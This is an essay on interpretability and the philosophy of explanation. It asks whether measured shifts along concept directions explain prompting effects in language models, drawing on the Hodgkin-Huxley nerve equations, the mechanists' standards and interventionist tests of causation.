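# What would count as a mechanistic explanation of a prompting effect in a language model

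## What happens inside a language model when the prompt changes

A language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text, called the prompt, and computes the probability of each possible next word. These probabilities depend on the prompt and on the model's weights, billions of numbers that are set during training and stay fixed afterwards. A prompting effect is a change in the model's output caused by a change in the prompt, with the weights unchanged. For example, adding "answer briefly" to a question can shorten the answer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the computations inside neural networks, want to know how such effects come about.

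In *Intrinsic Self-Correction in LLMs*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2025) had models continue the opening of a sentence, then told them to "Revise the previous completion to be clear, respectful, and non-toxic." The revised text was less toxic. In five of the six models they tested, the model's internal activations had also moved along a direction that runs from toxic towards non-toxic text. They conclude that this movement is "the mechanistic driver" of the improvement.

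That conclusion can be read in two ways. The shift in the model's internal numbers may be a step in the process by which the instruction changes the text, in which case finding it reveals part of how that process works. Or the shift may only restate the change in the text in numerical form, since a model about to produce polite words will presumably have internal numbers that go with polite words. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, warn against mistaking a re-description of what a model does for an account of the causes inside it. Which reading is right depends on how the computation runs and on what needs explaining.

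### From prompt to next word

The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. At this stage, the list for "bank" is the same whether the text is about rivers or money. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, each of which revises them. GPT-3 has 96 layers. An activation is the list of numbers the model computes at a given layer and token position. It has hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

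Layers revise an activation by adding to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, use the name residual stream for the running total at each token position: the original list for the token plus everything that the layers so far have added. Each layer makes two additions:

activation after the layer = activation before it + attention output + feed-forward output

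The feed-forward part works on each position separately, so no information moves between words at this step. It multiplies each position's activation by a matrix, applies a function that damps some values and lets others through, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

Attention heads bring the neighbouring words in. A layer has many heads, which run in parallel, and each computes three short lists from the activation at a position: a query, a key and a value. To update a position, the head compares that position's query with the key of every position up to and including it, by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and summing the products. It then turns these scores into weights that add up to one:

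weight on position j = exp(q · kⱼ / √d) ÷ the sum of the same expression over all available positions

Here q is the query, kⱼ the key at position j, and d the number of entries in a key. The head averages the values using these weights, converts the result back to full length, and adds it to the residual stream. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a text that begins "A scared, winged creature". A head that puts high weight on adjectives will add information from "scared" and "winged" to the activation at "creature", and verbs like "fly" become more likely as the next word than verbs like "debate".

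Without attention, a transformer could not use the earlier words in a prompt. Elhage and colleagues describe a transformer with no layers, which can predict the next token only from the current one. It can learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack", but an instruction twenty words back would not affect its prediction.

Attention heads take information only from the current position and earlier ones, so the activations over the text before an instruction are identical with and without it. The difference begins at the instruction's own tokens, and only attention heads can carry it to the positions where the reply is formed. Some heads may draw on the instruction directly, and others on intermediate positions that have already taken information from it. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states, as a general proposition, that the residual stream is the only channel through which a model's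 components communicate across layers and positions.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the activation at the final position by a matrix that yields one score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The same exponential formula turns the logits into probabilities. If the only candidates were "fool", "man" and "neighbour", with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be 67, 24 and 9 per cent. If an instruction then lowered only the logit of "fool", to 0, the probability of "fool" would fall to 21 per cent and that of "man" would rise to 58 per cent, even though the logit of "man" had not changed. Because the final activation is a sum, each logit is a sum too. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, show how to split a logit into one term for every attention head and feed-forward block, plus one for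 the original token. Each term measures a component's direct contribution to the logit, but not its indirect effect through changing what later layers compute.

The model then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the procedure for the next one. As Zhu and Zhu (2026) point out in *One Token Can Be Enough*, this gives a prompt a second way to influence a reply, because the tokens already generated become part of the context for those that follow. If a revised reply opens with an apology where the first draft opened with an insult, everything after that point continues a different text. An activation that researchers record halfway through the reply reflects both the instruction and the words already generated.

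### Concept directions and steering

An activation with two entries is a point on a plane, and one with 4,000 entries is a point in a 4,000-dimensional space, where the same formulas give distances and angles. Much research on language models relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that concepts correspond to directions in this space. Under this hypothesis, an activation lies further along the direction for "furriness" when furriness matters more in the text.

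A concept direction is a direction associated with a concept in this way. The usual method for finding one takes two sets of texts, one with the concept and one without, and records the activations at a chosen layer. It then subtracts one average from the other:

concept direction = mean activation with the concept − mean activation without it

*High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes this difference of means as a widely used estimator. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) lists one alternative that takes the difference in activations between a single pair of prompts, and another that collects many such differences and keeps the line along which they vary most.

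Suppose activations have only two dimensions, and three toxic texts give the activations (1, 1), (2, 2) and (0, 3), while three non-toxic texts give (4, 5), (3, 7) and (5, 6). The means are (1, 2) and (4, 6). Subtracting the toxic mean from the non-toxic mean gives the non-toxic direction, (3, 4). Its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so dividing by 5 gives a direction of length one, (0.6, 0.8).

Projection measures how far along the direction an activation lies. It multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds the products. For the text at (4, 5), this gives 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.4. The three toxic texts score between 1.4 and 2.8 and the non-toxic ones between 6.4 and 7.8, so the direction separates the two groups cleanly in this invented example. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) shows cases in real data where the groups overlap considerably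 along the difference-of-means line, even though a boundary at another angle would separate them fairly well.

The calculation also does not guarantee that the direction represents the concept it is named after, because it picks up every average difference between the two sets of texts. Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026) note in *AutoLexSteer* that such sets often also differ in length, syntax and answer format. If the non-toxic texts are longer, for example, the "non-toxic" direction partly represents text length.

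If a model's activation is (2, 3) without an instruction and (6, 6) with it, the prompt-induced shift is the difference, (4, 3), which has length 5. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree, from 1 (same direction) through 0 (at right angles) to −1 (opposite). It is the dot product of two vectors divided by both their lengths. For this shift and the direction (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, it is (0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 3) ÷ 5 = 0.96. A shift of (4, −3) would score 0. A shift of (0.4, 0.3) would also score 0.96, despite being ten times smaller, because cosine similarity ignores length.

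Cosines need careful interpretation in thousands of dimensions. Two random directions are nearly always close to right angles. Lee and colleagues give the spread of the cosine around zero as one divided by the square root of the number of dimensions, which is about 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions. A cosine of 0.2 would therefore be far larger than chance would produce. But the share of a shift's squared length that lies along a direction is the square of the cosine, so a cosine of 0.2 would mean that only 4 per cent lies along that direction and the other 96 per cent lies in other directions.

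Steering puts a direction to use. Researchers add a multiple of it to the model's activations while the model runs, and see whether the behaviour changes:

new activation = old activation + α × direction

The number α sets the strength of the push, and a negative value reverses its direction. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* describes how researchers at Anthropic fixed a "Golden Gate Bridge" direction inside Claude 3 Sonnet at ten times its normal maximum. They had found this direction by a different method from the one above. When asked about its physical form, the model said that it was the bridge.

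Steering and prompting can produce different activations that have the same projection on a given direction. In the invented example, steering (2, 3) with α = 4.8 gives (4.88, 6.84), whose projection on the non-toxic direction is 8.4. The activation under the instruction, (6, 6), has the same projection. Later layers receive the whole activation, so their input differs between the two cases.

Zhu and Zhu analyzed how closely steering can match prompting in a single attention head. A prompt adds tokens that the head can attend to, whereas steering changes the activation of an existing token. They prove that some change to an existing token can exactly reproduce an extra prompt token's effect on the head's output, if researchers can alter how much weight the existing token receives without altering the value it contributes. The proof covers one layer and assumes that the rest of the context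 stays fixed. The required change also depends on the query, so a change that works at one position can fail at another, and a match is generally harder to maintain with longer prompts. Zhu and Zhu leave open whether a set of such changes could reproduce a prompt's effect across a whole model.

### What there is to explain

The equations that describe tokens, heads and layers are the same for the polite reply and the rude one, so they cannot by themselves explain why the replies differ. Millière and Buckner argue more generally that even a complete mathematical description of a language model would not, on its own, explain its behaviour in a specific context. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) observe in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that the search for a mechanism usually starts with a careful characterisation of the phenomenon. For a prompting effect, the phenomenon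 is the difference between the model's behaviour under one prompt and its behaviour under another.

In *Making a Difference*, the philosopher Lipton argues that many why-questions have the form "why this rather than that?", and that the answer depends on the "that", which he calls the foil. A drought may explain why India had a famine this year rather than in other years, but it does not explain why India had a famine when another country with the same drought did not. The government's failure to stock food may explain that. On Lipton's view, we explain a contrast by citing a cause that made the difference between the two cases.

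Causes have foils as well. *The Metaphysics of Causation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2022) describes Jonathan Schaffer's proposal that a causal claim has four places, so that one thing rather than another caused one outcome rather than another. For example, smoking a pack a day rather than nothing may have caused someone's lung cancer, while smoking one pack rather than two did not. A prompting effect has the same form, since the model produced one output rather than another because it received one prompt rather than another.

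If the foil for the revised reply is the model's first draft, the two runs differ in several ways, because the second has the draft in its context, a request to rewrite it, and the words "clear, respectful, and non-toxic". If the foil is a reply to "Revise the previous completion" and nothing more, only the adjectives differ. If that bare request lowered toxicity just as much, the adjectives would not explain the difference between the draft and the revision. Models also usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can yield a rude reply on one run and a mild one on the next. The contrast is therefore best stated in probabilities, or in rates over many runs.

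Language models are unusually well suited to this kind of question because researchers can run the same weights on the same text and change a single phrase. Lipton remarks that the ideal experiment would compare an instance with itself in a world where the effect did not occur, but that scientists normally settle for the most similar case they can find.

People who ask why a prompt had its effect may be asking about a single run or about a general pattern. They may want to know why this model gave this polite reply on this occasion. Interpretability researchers call an answer to that question a local explanation, according to Ferrando and colleagues. Or they may want to know how instructions of this kind lower toxicity in general. Philosophers draw the same distinction between "the drought caused the famine" and "drowsy driving causes crashes".

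The two questions can have different answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a golfer whose ball hits a tree and rebounds into the hole. Hitting the tree caused this hole-in-one, though hitting trees does not generally cause holes-in-one. Likewise, one word of an instruction might turn a particular reply towards a harmless topic through a process that plays no part in a thousand other runs. An average over a thousand runs can also show a smooth pattern that no single run follows.

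It is a separate question why training produced a model that reacts to such instructions at all. *Mechanistic Indicators* answers that models learn whatever distinctions reduce their errors in predicting the next token. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) separates such questions using a scheme from the ethologist Niko Tinbergen, who in 1963 distinguished the mechanism that causes an animal's behaviour from, among other things, the function the behaviour serves. For prompting effects there is a further reason to set training history aside. The weights are the same under both prompts, so although the polite reply depends on training, training cannot explain why the model gives that reply under one prompt and not the other.

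## The nerve impulse: equations that predicted before the mechanism was known

In *A Quantitative Description of Membrane Current and Its Application to Conduction*, the physiologists Hodgkin and Huxley (1952) gave equations for the electrical pulse that travels along a nerve fibre, and used them to calculate its shape and speed. They acknowledged that they did not know what in the fibre's membrane lets the current through. Philosophers of biology often discuss this case, and they still disagree about whether the equations explain the pulse. The same disagreement can arise over a language model's activations, since researchers can measure how a prompt shifts them without knowing how the prompt produces the shift.

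### The pulse and its currents

A resting neuron has a voltage across its membrane, with the inside 60 to 70 millivolts more negative than the outside. If a stimulus pushes this voltage past a threshold, it rises rapidly to about +35 millivolts, falls slightly below its resting value and then returns to it. Physiologists call this pulse an action potential. During the refractory period that follows, the neuron responds weakly or not at all to a second stimulus.

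In 1939, Hodgkin and Huxley found that the inside of the nerve fibre becomes positive during the pulse, as Huxley recalled in *From overshoot to voltage clamp* (2002). A membrane that had only become leaky would lose its voltage without reversing it. The actual process was hard to work out because the voltage affects how easily ions cross the membrane, and the current those ions carry changes the voltage in turn.

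From 1948 the two men broke this loop with a voltage clamp, a device that holds the membrane at a voltage the experimenter chooses and measures the current needed to keep it there. They worked on the giant axon of the squid, a nerve fibre about half a millimetre thick, which is wide enough to fit an electrode inside. They separated the sodium ion current from the potassium ion current by comparing fibres in sea water with fibres in a solution with choline in place of sodium.

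Raising the voltage increased the membrane's conductance to sodium (how easily sodium crosses it), but only briefly. The conductance to potassium rose more slowly and stayed high for as long as the voltage did. Sodium tends to flow into the cell and potassium out of it, so the sodium current makes the pulse rise and the potassium current makes it fall. A change of only 4 millivolts can multiply the sodium conductance by 2.7.

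Hodgkin and Huxley also found that the sodium current followed the same course over time when they reduced the sodium outside the fibre until the current ran backwards. They concluded that the conductance depends on the voltage across the membrane and not on the current through it.

### The 1952 equations

The central equation adds up four currents:

I = C · dV/dt + gK · n⁴ · (V − VK) + gNa · m³h · (V − VNa) + gL · (V − VL)

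I is the total current, V the voltage measured from its resting value, and C the membrane's capacity to store charge. The second term is the potassium current, the third the sodium current, and the last a small leak of other ions. Each of these three terms contains a maximum conductance (gK, gNa or gL) and, in brackets, a driving force, which is the difference between the present voltage and the voltage at which there would be no net flow of those ions. The factors n⁴ and m³h, which lie between 0 and 1, give the fraction of the maximum conductance available at a given moment.

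The variables n, m and h all follow a rule of the same form:

dn/dt = α(1 − n) − βn

The rates α and β depend only on the voltage. Hodgkin and Huxley chose formulas for them that fitted their clamp records.

They raised n to the fourth power because the potassium conductance starts to rise only after a delay, but begins to fall at once when the voltage returns to rest. If n climbs from 0 towards 1 with a time constant of one millisecond, after half a millisecond n has reached 0.39, but n⁴ is only 0.02. If n falls from 1 towards 0 at the same rate, after half a millisecond n is 0.61 and n⁴ has already dropped to 0.14. The fourth power also magnifies changes in n. In one axon n tripled, from 0.315 at rest to 0.961 at a voltage 109 millivolts higher, while the potassium conductance grew 86-fold. A fifth or sixth power might have fitted the delay better, but they judged that the improvement was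 not worth the extra complication.

The sodium conductance rises and then falls even while the clamp keeps the voltage up. One variable, m, rises quickly to produce the increase, and another, h, falls more slowly to bring the conductance back down. A single variable with a more complicated equation could have described the same rise and fall, but two variables with simpler equations were easier to work with.

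Hodgkin and Huxley offered a physical interpretation of these formulas. If potassium could cross the membrane only where four particles were all in position, and each was in position with probability n, all four would be in position with probability n⁴. Similarly, the formula for sodium would be m³h if sodium could cross only where three activating molecules were in place and a blocking molecule was not. They warned that this interpretation was "unlikely to provide a correct picture of the membrane".

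Hodgkin and Huxley fitted the equations to clamped fibres, then used them without further adjustment to calculate what an unclamped fibre would do. The speed of a travelling pulse was an unknown in the equation, so they guessed a speed and solved the equation step by step. If the guess was wrong, the calculated voltage headed towards infinity. It returned to rest at only one speed, 18.8 metres per second, for a fibre in which they had measured 21.2. They also reproduced the refractory period and a less obvious effect, the pulse that a fibre fires when an inward current stops. The calculated pulse had too sharp a peak, however, and they could not satisfactorily explain why the calculated exchange of potassium across the membrane was too large.

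Despite this success, they wrote that the equations might be no more than "an empirical description of the time-course of the changes in permeability". They thought equations of a very different form would probably have predicted the fibre's behaviour equally well, so the good fit was no evidence for the particles. But they considered it established that fairly simple permeability changes, of the kind they had measured, "are a sufficient explanation of the wide range of phenomena" that the equations fitted.

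These two statements concern different questions. Hodgkin and Huxley thought they could explain why the voltage rises and falls as it does, given how the conductances change, but said they could not explain why the conductances change in this way when the voltage changes. The philosopher Craver's summary in *Physical Law and Mechanistic Explanation in the Hodgkin and Huxley Model* (2008), that they "insist that their model is not an explanation", is therefore too broad.

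### What ion channels added

In the 1960s Bertil Hille and Clay Armstrong proposed that sodium and potassium ions cross the membrane through separate protein pores, with gates that open and close them. They called the pores channels. In *When mechanistic models explain*, Craver quotes Hille's recollection that, at Biophysical Society meetings between 1965 and 1973, prominent scientists would ask anyone who used the word "channel" to first declare that it had no mechanistic implications.

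Direct evidence came with patch clamping, a technique from the late 1970s that records the current through a single channel. Levy's *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's Achievement?* describes recordings of sodium channels that Sigworth and Neher published in 1980. The current through one channel switches on and off at random, but the sum of several hundred such records is a smooth curve much like the current through a whole cell. Biochemists also isolated the channel proteins and worked out their structure.

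The 1952 picture turned out to be partly right. As Levy reports, the potassium channel does have four subunits, which change shape as it opens, but they do not travel from one side of the membrane to the other. A ball of protein on a chain can swing into the pore and plug it, which is close to the blocking molecule that Hodgkin and Huxley imagined. They also reasoned that something with a large electric charge must move inside the membrane when the conductance changes. They saw no current from such a movement, and estimated that it could hardly exceed a few per cent of the sodium current. Later researchers detected a very slight movement of charge as sodium channels open. It seems to play no part in the nerve's signal, but Craver notes that every present-day account of how the channel senses voltage has to accommodate it.

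Knowing about the channels let physiologists answer questions that the equations left open. Anyone with the 1952 equations could set the sodium conductance to zero and calculate that the pulse would disappear, but the equations don't show what would cause this in a real fibre. Physiologists now know that tetrodotoxin does, because it blocks sodium channels. They also know that cutting the chain that holds the protein ball would keep a channel from shutting off.

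### The new mechanists' standards

A group of philosophers known as the new mechanists drew a general account of explanation from cases like this one. In their best-known definition, by Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver, mechanisms are "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting set-up to an end state (quoted in Levy). In the nerve, the entities include channels and ions, the activities include opening and diffusing, and the organisation includes the order in which the two kinds of channel open. On this view, explaining the pulse means describing how these together produce it.

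A phenomenal model, in Craver's terms, reproduces how a system's outputs depend on its inputs but does not describe what happens between them. Ptolemy's system of circles predicts where the planets will appear, but nobody now thinks it explains why they move. The formulas for n, m and h are also phenomenal models, since a table of numbers could have replaced them without loss.

Craver argues that prediction is not enough, because knowing the mechanism lets people control a system under a wider range of conditions. He cites Daniel Povinelli's experiments with chimpanzees, which used a stick to push a peanut out of a clear tube. Some learned to avoid a trap in the tube's floor by inserting the stick at the end furthest from the peanut. When Povinelli turned the tube over, so that the trap was on top and harmless, they kept following the rule. They had learned that the rule worked but not why,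 so they could not tell when it was no longer needed.

A mechanism sketch falls between a phenomenal model and a complete description. It describes some parts and activities but leaves gaps. Filler terms hide gaps that an honest writer would mark with a question mark or an empty box. Craver's examples include "activate", "inhibit", "encode", "process" and "represent", which name a kind of step without explaining how it happens. He accepts such a term when the writer acknowledges the gap, or when the field already knows what the term stands for, as with "coding" in DNA. The danger is that people forget the term was provisional and believe they understand the step. "Channel" was a filler term in 1965, but it no longer was by the time biochemists had sequenced the channel proteins.

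Craver also separates how-possibly models, which are guesses about parts that could produce the behaviour, from how-actually models, which describe the parts that do produce it. For example, a person can multiply numbers with a slide rule, but most people do not. The gating particles of 1952 were a how-possibly model. Adding detail does not turn such a model into a how-actually one, because a very detailed account can still be wrong, and an account can be correct as far as it goes even if it is vague.

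Craver gives several tests for telling real parts from fictions. A real part has a stable set of properties. Independent methods can detect it, and experimenters can use it to change other things. It exists under the conditions in question, not only in contrived laboratory set-ups, and it matters to the behaviour that needs explaining. For activities, he borrows a test from James Woodward's theory of causation. If one feature acts on another, changing the first should change the second.

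In 2011, Kaplan and Craver turned these ideas into a requirement for mathematical models, called the model-to-mechanism mapping requirement, or 3M. Ross (2015) quotes it in full in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*. In an explanatory model, the variables must correspond to parts, activities, properties or organisational features of the mechanism, and the mathematical dependencies among the variables must correspond to causal relations among the parts. Ross points out that Kaplan and Craver leave open how much must correspond. Elsewhere, Kaplan requires only that at least one variable match an identifiable part and at least one dependency match a causal relation, and adds that explanations improve as they include more of the relevant mechanism.

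The 1952 equation meets this weaker demand. The sodium and potassium currents were real, the clamp experiments had separated them, and conductance depended on voltage as the equation described. But the variables n, m and h matched nothing anyone had identified at the time. An explanatory model can therefore contain parts that are only fitted curves, so each part needs to be judged separately.

### Three defences of the equations

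Weber (2006), in *Causes without Mechanisms*, holds that the equations do explain. On his view it does not matter that Hodgkin and Huxley fitted some of their formulas to data, nor that their guesses about the mechanism were false. The model contains what he calls invariant generalizations, which continue to hold when conditions change, and physical laws do much of the work. One of these, the Nernst equation, gives the voltage at which an ion stops flowing on balance:

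equilibrium voltage ≈ 25 mV × ln(concentration outside ÷ concentration inside)

If there is twenty times as much potassium inside the fibre as outside, the potassium current stops at about −75 millivolts. Ohm's law gives the current from the conductance and the driving force. Once the conductances are known, these laws determine how the voltage will change, whatever the channels are made of. The equations were fitted to fibres whose voltage was clamped and also worked for fibres whose voltage was free to change, which was a demanding test of their invariance.

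Craver answers that one can derive a result from general truths without explaining it. People can predict a storm from a falling barometer, and it is even true that if the barometer were falling, a storm would be coming, but the barometer does not explain the storm. Equations also do not show which quantity is the cause. The same formula gives a pendulum's period from its length and its length from its period, although the length causes the period and not the other way round.

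This is right about bare equations but applies less to the nerve model, which came with experiments that settled the direction of cause: the clamp set the voltage, and the conductance changed in response. Craver accepts that the equations explain a considerable amount once someone adds this kind of knowledge. His objection still holds for the conductance changes themselves, because the laws of physics that Weber cites explain how much current flows through an open membrane, but not why the membrane opens.

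Levy defends the model on different grounds, reading it as an abstraction, which leaves details out because they make no difference to the question. A sketch leaves details out because its makers do not know them, and it improves when they fill the gaps. The nerve model treats the membrane as a very large number of independent gates, each either open or closed, which open at random with a probability that depends on the voltage. The conductance of the whole membrane is then the number of open gates times the conductance of one.

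This accounts for how random events in single molecules add up to a smooth and repeatable pulse. If each of 100 gates is open with probability 0.3, the number open typically varies by about 15 per cent around its average. With a million gates, it varies by about 0.15 per cent. The calculation does not depend on what a gate looks like, and patch-clamp recordings confirmed the picture before anyone knew the channels' structure in detail. Levy also points to evidence that Hodgkin and Huxley had in 1952. They had ruled out one rival idea, that a charged carrier molecule moves sodium across the membrane, because it implied a large outward current that they did not see. They also knew that warming the fibre made the sodium conductance rise faster but hardly raised its maximum, as expected if heat speeds up the gates without adding new ones. Levy concedes that they never stated the gating picture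 in an organised way.

Craver accepts that higher-level explanations can leave out molecular detail. But he argues that Hodgkin and Huxley wanted to explain the exact shape of the pulse, which required knowing why the conductance changes when it does. Levy also says that the model offers little explanation of the gates' opening, but he and Craver disagree about whether this is a fault in the model. There seems little reason to consider it one, given how Hodgkin and Huxley described their own result.

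Ross goes further and describes an explanation of why very different neurons behave alike, which works only because it leaves the mechanism out. In 1948 Hodgkin found that some neurons, which he called class I, fire very slowly when the input current is weak and speed up smoothly as it grows, while others start abruptly at a high rate. Class I neurons occur in many animals, and their molecular makeup varies greatly. There are over 100 types of potassium channel alone, and a single neuron typically uses more than a dozen types of channel.

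In 1986 Ermentrout and Kopell proved that a whole family of models, all those that pass from rest to firing by one particular kind of transition, can be transformed into a single equation:

θ′ = (1 − cos θ) + (1 + cos θ) · r

Here θ is the neuron's position on a circle that runs from rest through threshold and pulse and back, and r is the input. When r is negative, the neuron settles at a position where θ′ is zero. When r is positive, θ′ is always positive, so the neuron keeps going round the circle and fires once each time. The firing rate is proportional to the square root of r, so it rises smoothly from zero, as Hodgkin had observed.

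The variable θ corresponds to no part of any neuron, so the equation fails the mapping requirement, and adding the channels of one cell would make it false of the others. Kaplan and Craver had written that a similar pattern in other systems does nothing to explain the original phenomenon and only shows that there are more phenomena to explain. Ross replies that here the similarity is the phenomenon to be explained. This reply is convincing when the question is why different neurons behave alike. Ross grants that the equation alone might only describe the neurons, and that the explanation comes from showing how models of different cells reduce to it. A mechanism can still explain why one particular neuron belongs to class I.

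### Which parts, and how much detail

People who agree to look for mechanisms still need to know what to count as a part. In *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, Franklin-Hall (2016) takes a neuron that receives a chemical signal at one end and releases one at the other, and divides it into four chunks of equal length. The signal changes the first chunk, which changes the second, and so on until the last one releases the chemical. This is plainly a bad explanation, even though every step is true and causal and the account has organised parts.

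Craver's tests were meant to pick out good parts, but Franklin-Hall finds that quarter-neurons pass them. Instruments can detect their properties, experimenters can act on them to change something else, and they exist in healthy cells. Their relevant properties are as stable as the behaviour they produce. They also pass a stricter test Craver proposed later, which requires that changing the part changes the behaviour of the whole and that activating the whole changes the part. Scientists do recognise channels and reject quarter-neurons, but defining good parts as the ones scientists accept would only describe their practice without explaining it.

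The right amount of detail is just as unclear. Many mechanists want to explain a system by only its immediate parts, which leaves atoms out of an account of the nerve pulse. Franklin-Hall asks why, if describing the parts improves the explanation, describing the parts of those parts should not improve it further. The objection is that the mechanists' view of explanation is incomplete, "a story half-told", rather than false.

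A language model with 96 layers can be divided in the same way. An instruction changes the output of the first 24 layers, which changes the output of the next 24, and so on to the reply. This description is true of any prompting effect, so it explains almost nothing about a particular one. Stating the contrast precisely rules out some components, because a component that computes exactly the same thing under both prompts cannot carry the difference between them. But researchers must still choose whether to treat blocks of layers, attention heads or directions in activation space as the parts. The problem is especially acute for concept directions, because an activation space contains infinitely many directions and a researcher picks one by choosing which texts to average.

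### Whether "the prompt activates the concept" is a filler term

Millière and Buckner apply the mechanists' view to language models and describe one way an explanation can fall short of it. They use the term "Re-description Fallacy" for the mistake of thinking that a debate about the causal mechanisms inside a model can be settled just by describing what the model does as next-token prediction or matrix multiplication.

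This definition does not cover concept directions. A researcher who finds that an instruction moved a model's activations towards "non-toxic" has measured something that differs between the two prompts and may be a cause of the change in behaviour. Craver's warning about filler terms is a better starting point for arguing that the finding only restates that change.

The verb in "The prompt activates the concept" is on his list. Sometimes the sentence means only that activations lie further along the concept direction with the prompt than without it, which is a measurement and makes no claim about a process. But if the sentence is meant to explain how the prompt changes the reply, "activates" is a filler term. It stands in for the transfer of information from the instruction to later positions, the computation that moves the activation along the direction, and whatever later layers do to turn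 that movement into different logits. It does not specify which components do any of this, or whether the later layers use that direction at all.

Only attention heads move information between positions, which fills part of the gap. But the account is still a sketch until researchers find out which heads carry the instruction's influence and what they copy.

"The permeability rises" was also a filler term in 1952, and a very useful one. Hodgkin and Huxley acknowledged the gap in their explanation, but they had measured how much a given voltage raises the conductance and how much current a given conductance lets through. The equivalent for a concept direction would be to measure how far a given prompt moves the activations and how much a movement of that size, by itself, changes the output. Recording the activations and replies under two prompts provides only the first measurement.

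To defend the phrase as Levy defends the nerve model, by saying that it leaves the heads out on purpose, researchers would first need evidence that interactions between heads make little difference to the prompting effect in question. Levy's defence relies on gates that act independently, so that their conductances add up. Attention heads are not independent in this way, because each one also affects what later layers compute. The effect of changing many heads together can therefore differ from the sum of their separate effects.

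## How to tell a cause from a correlate inside a model

Hodgkin and Huxley knew that voltage changes sodium conductance because a voltage clamp let them set the voltage. The philosopher James Woodward's theory of causation, interventionism, is based on this difference between setting a quantity and observing it. In his view, X causes Y if setting X to some other value, in the right way, would change Y or its probability. Researchers who edit a language model's activations rely on the same idea. They can go wrong by changing more than X, or by giving X a value it would never otherwise take.

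### Setting a value instead of observing it

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, Woodward explains the idea with the barometer that Craver also uses as an example. Low air pressure both lowers the reading and brings the storm, so someone who sees a low reading should expect a storm, but someone who turns the needle down by hand should not. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes "do" for a value that someone has set:

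P(storm | reading is low) > P(storm)

P(storm | do(reading is low)) = P(storm)

An activation recorded during a reply could be like a barometer, which falls before a storm but doesn't cause it. If a revised reply opens politely, the opening affects both the later activations and the later words. An activation's position along the non-toxic direction would then correlate with the later words even if it had no effect on them.

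Recording more replies may not show whether an internal change causes a prompting effect or only accompanies it. Let x be 1 with an instruction and 0 without it, let s be the shift along a concept direction, and let y be the change in the output. One model might compute s = x and then y = s, which makes the shift a mediator, an internal variable through which the instruction has its effect. Another might compute s = x and y = x, with the shift as a by-product. Both models produce the same x, s and y for every prompt, but setting s directly changes y only in the first model.

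Decoding a concept from a model's activations does not show that the concept affects the model's output. Millière and Buckner give the analogy of block letters thrown into a pond. The right instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word.

Woodward sets four conditions on a fair test. Suppose a researcher uses some means, I, to change X and see whether Y changes:

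- I alone determines X, so that X no longer responds to its usual causes.
- I does not affect Y by any route that bypasses X.
- Nothing that causes I affects Y by a route that bypasses X.
- I leaves every other cause of Y as it was, except those on the path from I through X to Y.

An intervention should affect the outcome only through the variable it changes. A drug trial without a placebo group can break this condition, because patients may recover from the experience of treatment and not from the drug. The intervention also should not depend on anything else that causes the outcome. An experimenter who sets a barometer according to the air pressure breaks this second condition, and the reading will still predict the storm even though the experimenter chose it freely.

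Steering does not automatically meet these conditions. Adding a vector leaves the prompt's own contribution to the activation in place, so the edit alone does not set the activation's value along that direction. Replacing the activation's projection on the direction with a fixed number does. It is harder to rule out that the edit changes the output through some other property. If a "non-toxic" direction also reflects text length, pushing the activation along it may lower toxicity only by making replies shorter, in which case the push tests the effect of the activation without isolating the effect of the concept.

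Woodward also distinguishes interventions that only assign a value from those that must be possible in some further sense. In a language model, code can set an activation to any value, including values that no ordinary input produces. Setting an extreme value shows how later layers respond to it, but they may respond differently when a prompt changes the activation much less.

### A toy model with three numbers

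Suppose that an activation halfway through a model has three entries, a, b and c, all of which are 0 without a certain prompt. The prompt sets a and b to 1 and leaves c at 0. The later layers then compute

output = a + 2c

The prompt therefore raises the output from 0 to 1. The shift is (1, 1, 0), and its cosine with the b direction is 1 ÷ √2, or about 0.71. In a real model, a cosine that high would be far above what chance would produce, yet b has no effect on the output. Steering has the opposite weakness, because adding 1 to c raises the output by 2, twice the prompt's effect, even though the prompt doesn't change c.

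In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) define three tests that use only values observed on ordinary inputs, and they have used these tests to audit published features for recognising familiar names. All three use the natural contrast as a yardstick, meaning the difference in behaviour between two matched inputs. For a prompting effect, this contrast is the output with the prompt minus the output without it.

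Installation copies an internal value from the run that shows the behaviour into the run that does not. Removal copies the value the other way:

installation = (output without the prompt, value installed − output without the prompt) ÷ natural contrast

removal = (output with the prompt − output with the prompt, value removed) ÷ natural contrast

Rescue starts with the prompt present. Researchers edit an earlier part of the model so that the behaviour weakens, then restore one later value while the edit stays active:

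rescue = (output after restoring − output after the edit) ÷ (normal output − output after the edit)

In practice, Che and Li average each difference over many pairs of inputs before dividing. In the toy model, the three entries compare as follows:

| Entry | Cosine with the shift | Effect of steering by +1 | Installation | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.71 | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| b | 0.71 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
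| c | 0 | +2 | 0 | 0 |

Installing c has no effect because c is 0 with or without the prompt. Rescue is consistent with the other tests here. If an earlier edit holds all three entries at 0 despite the prompt, restoring a brings back the whole output, and restoring b or c brings back none of it.

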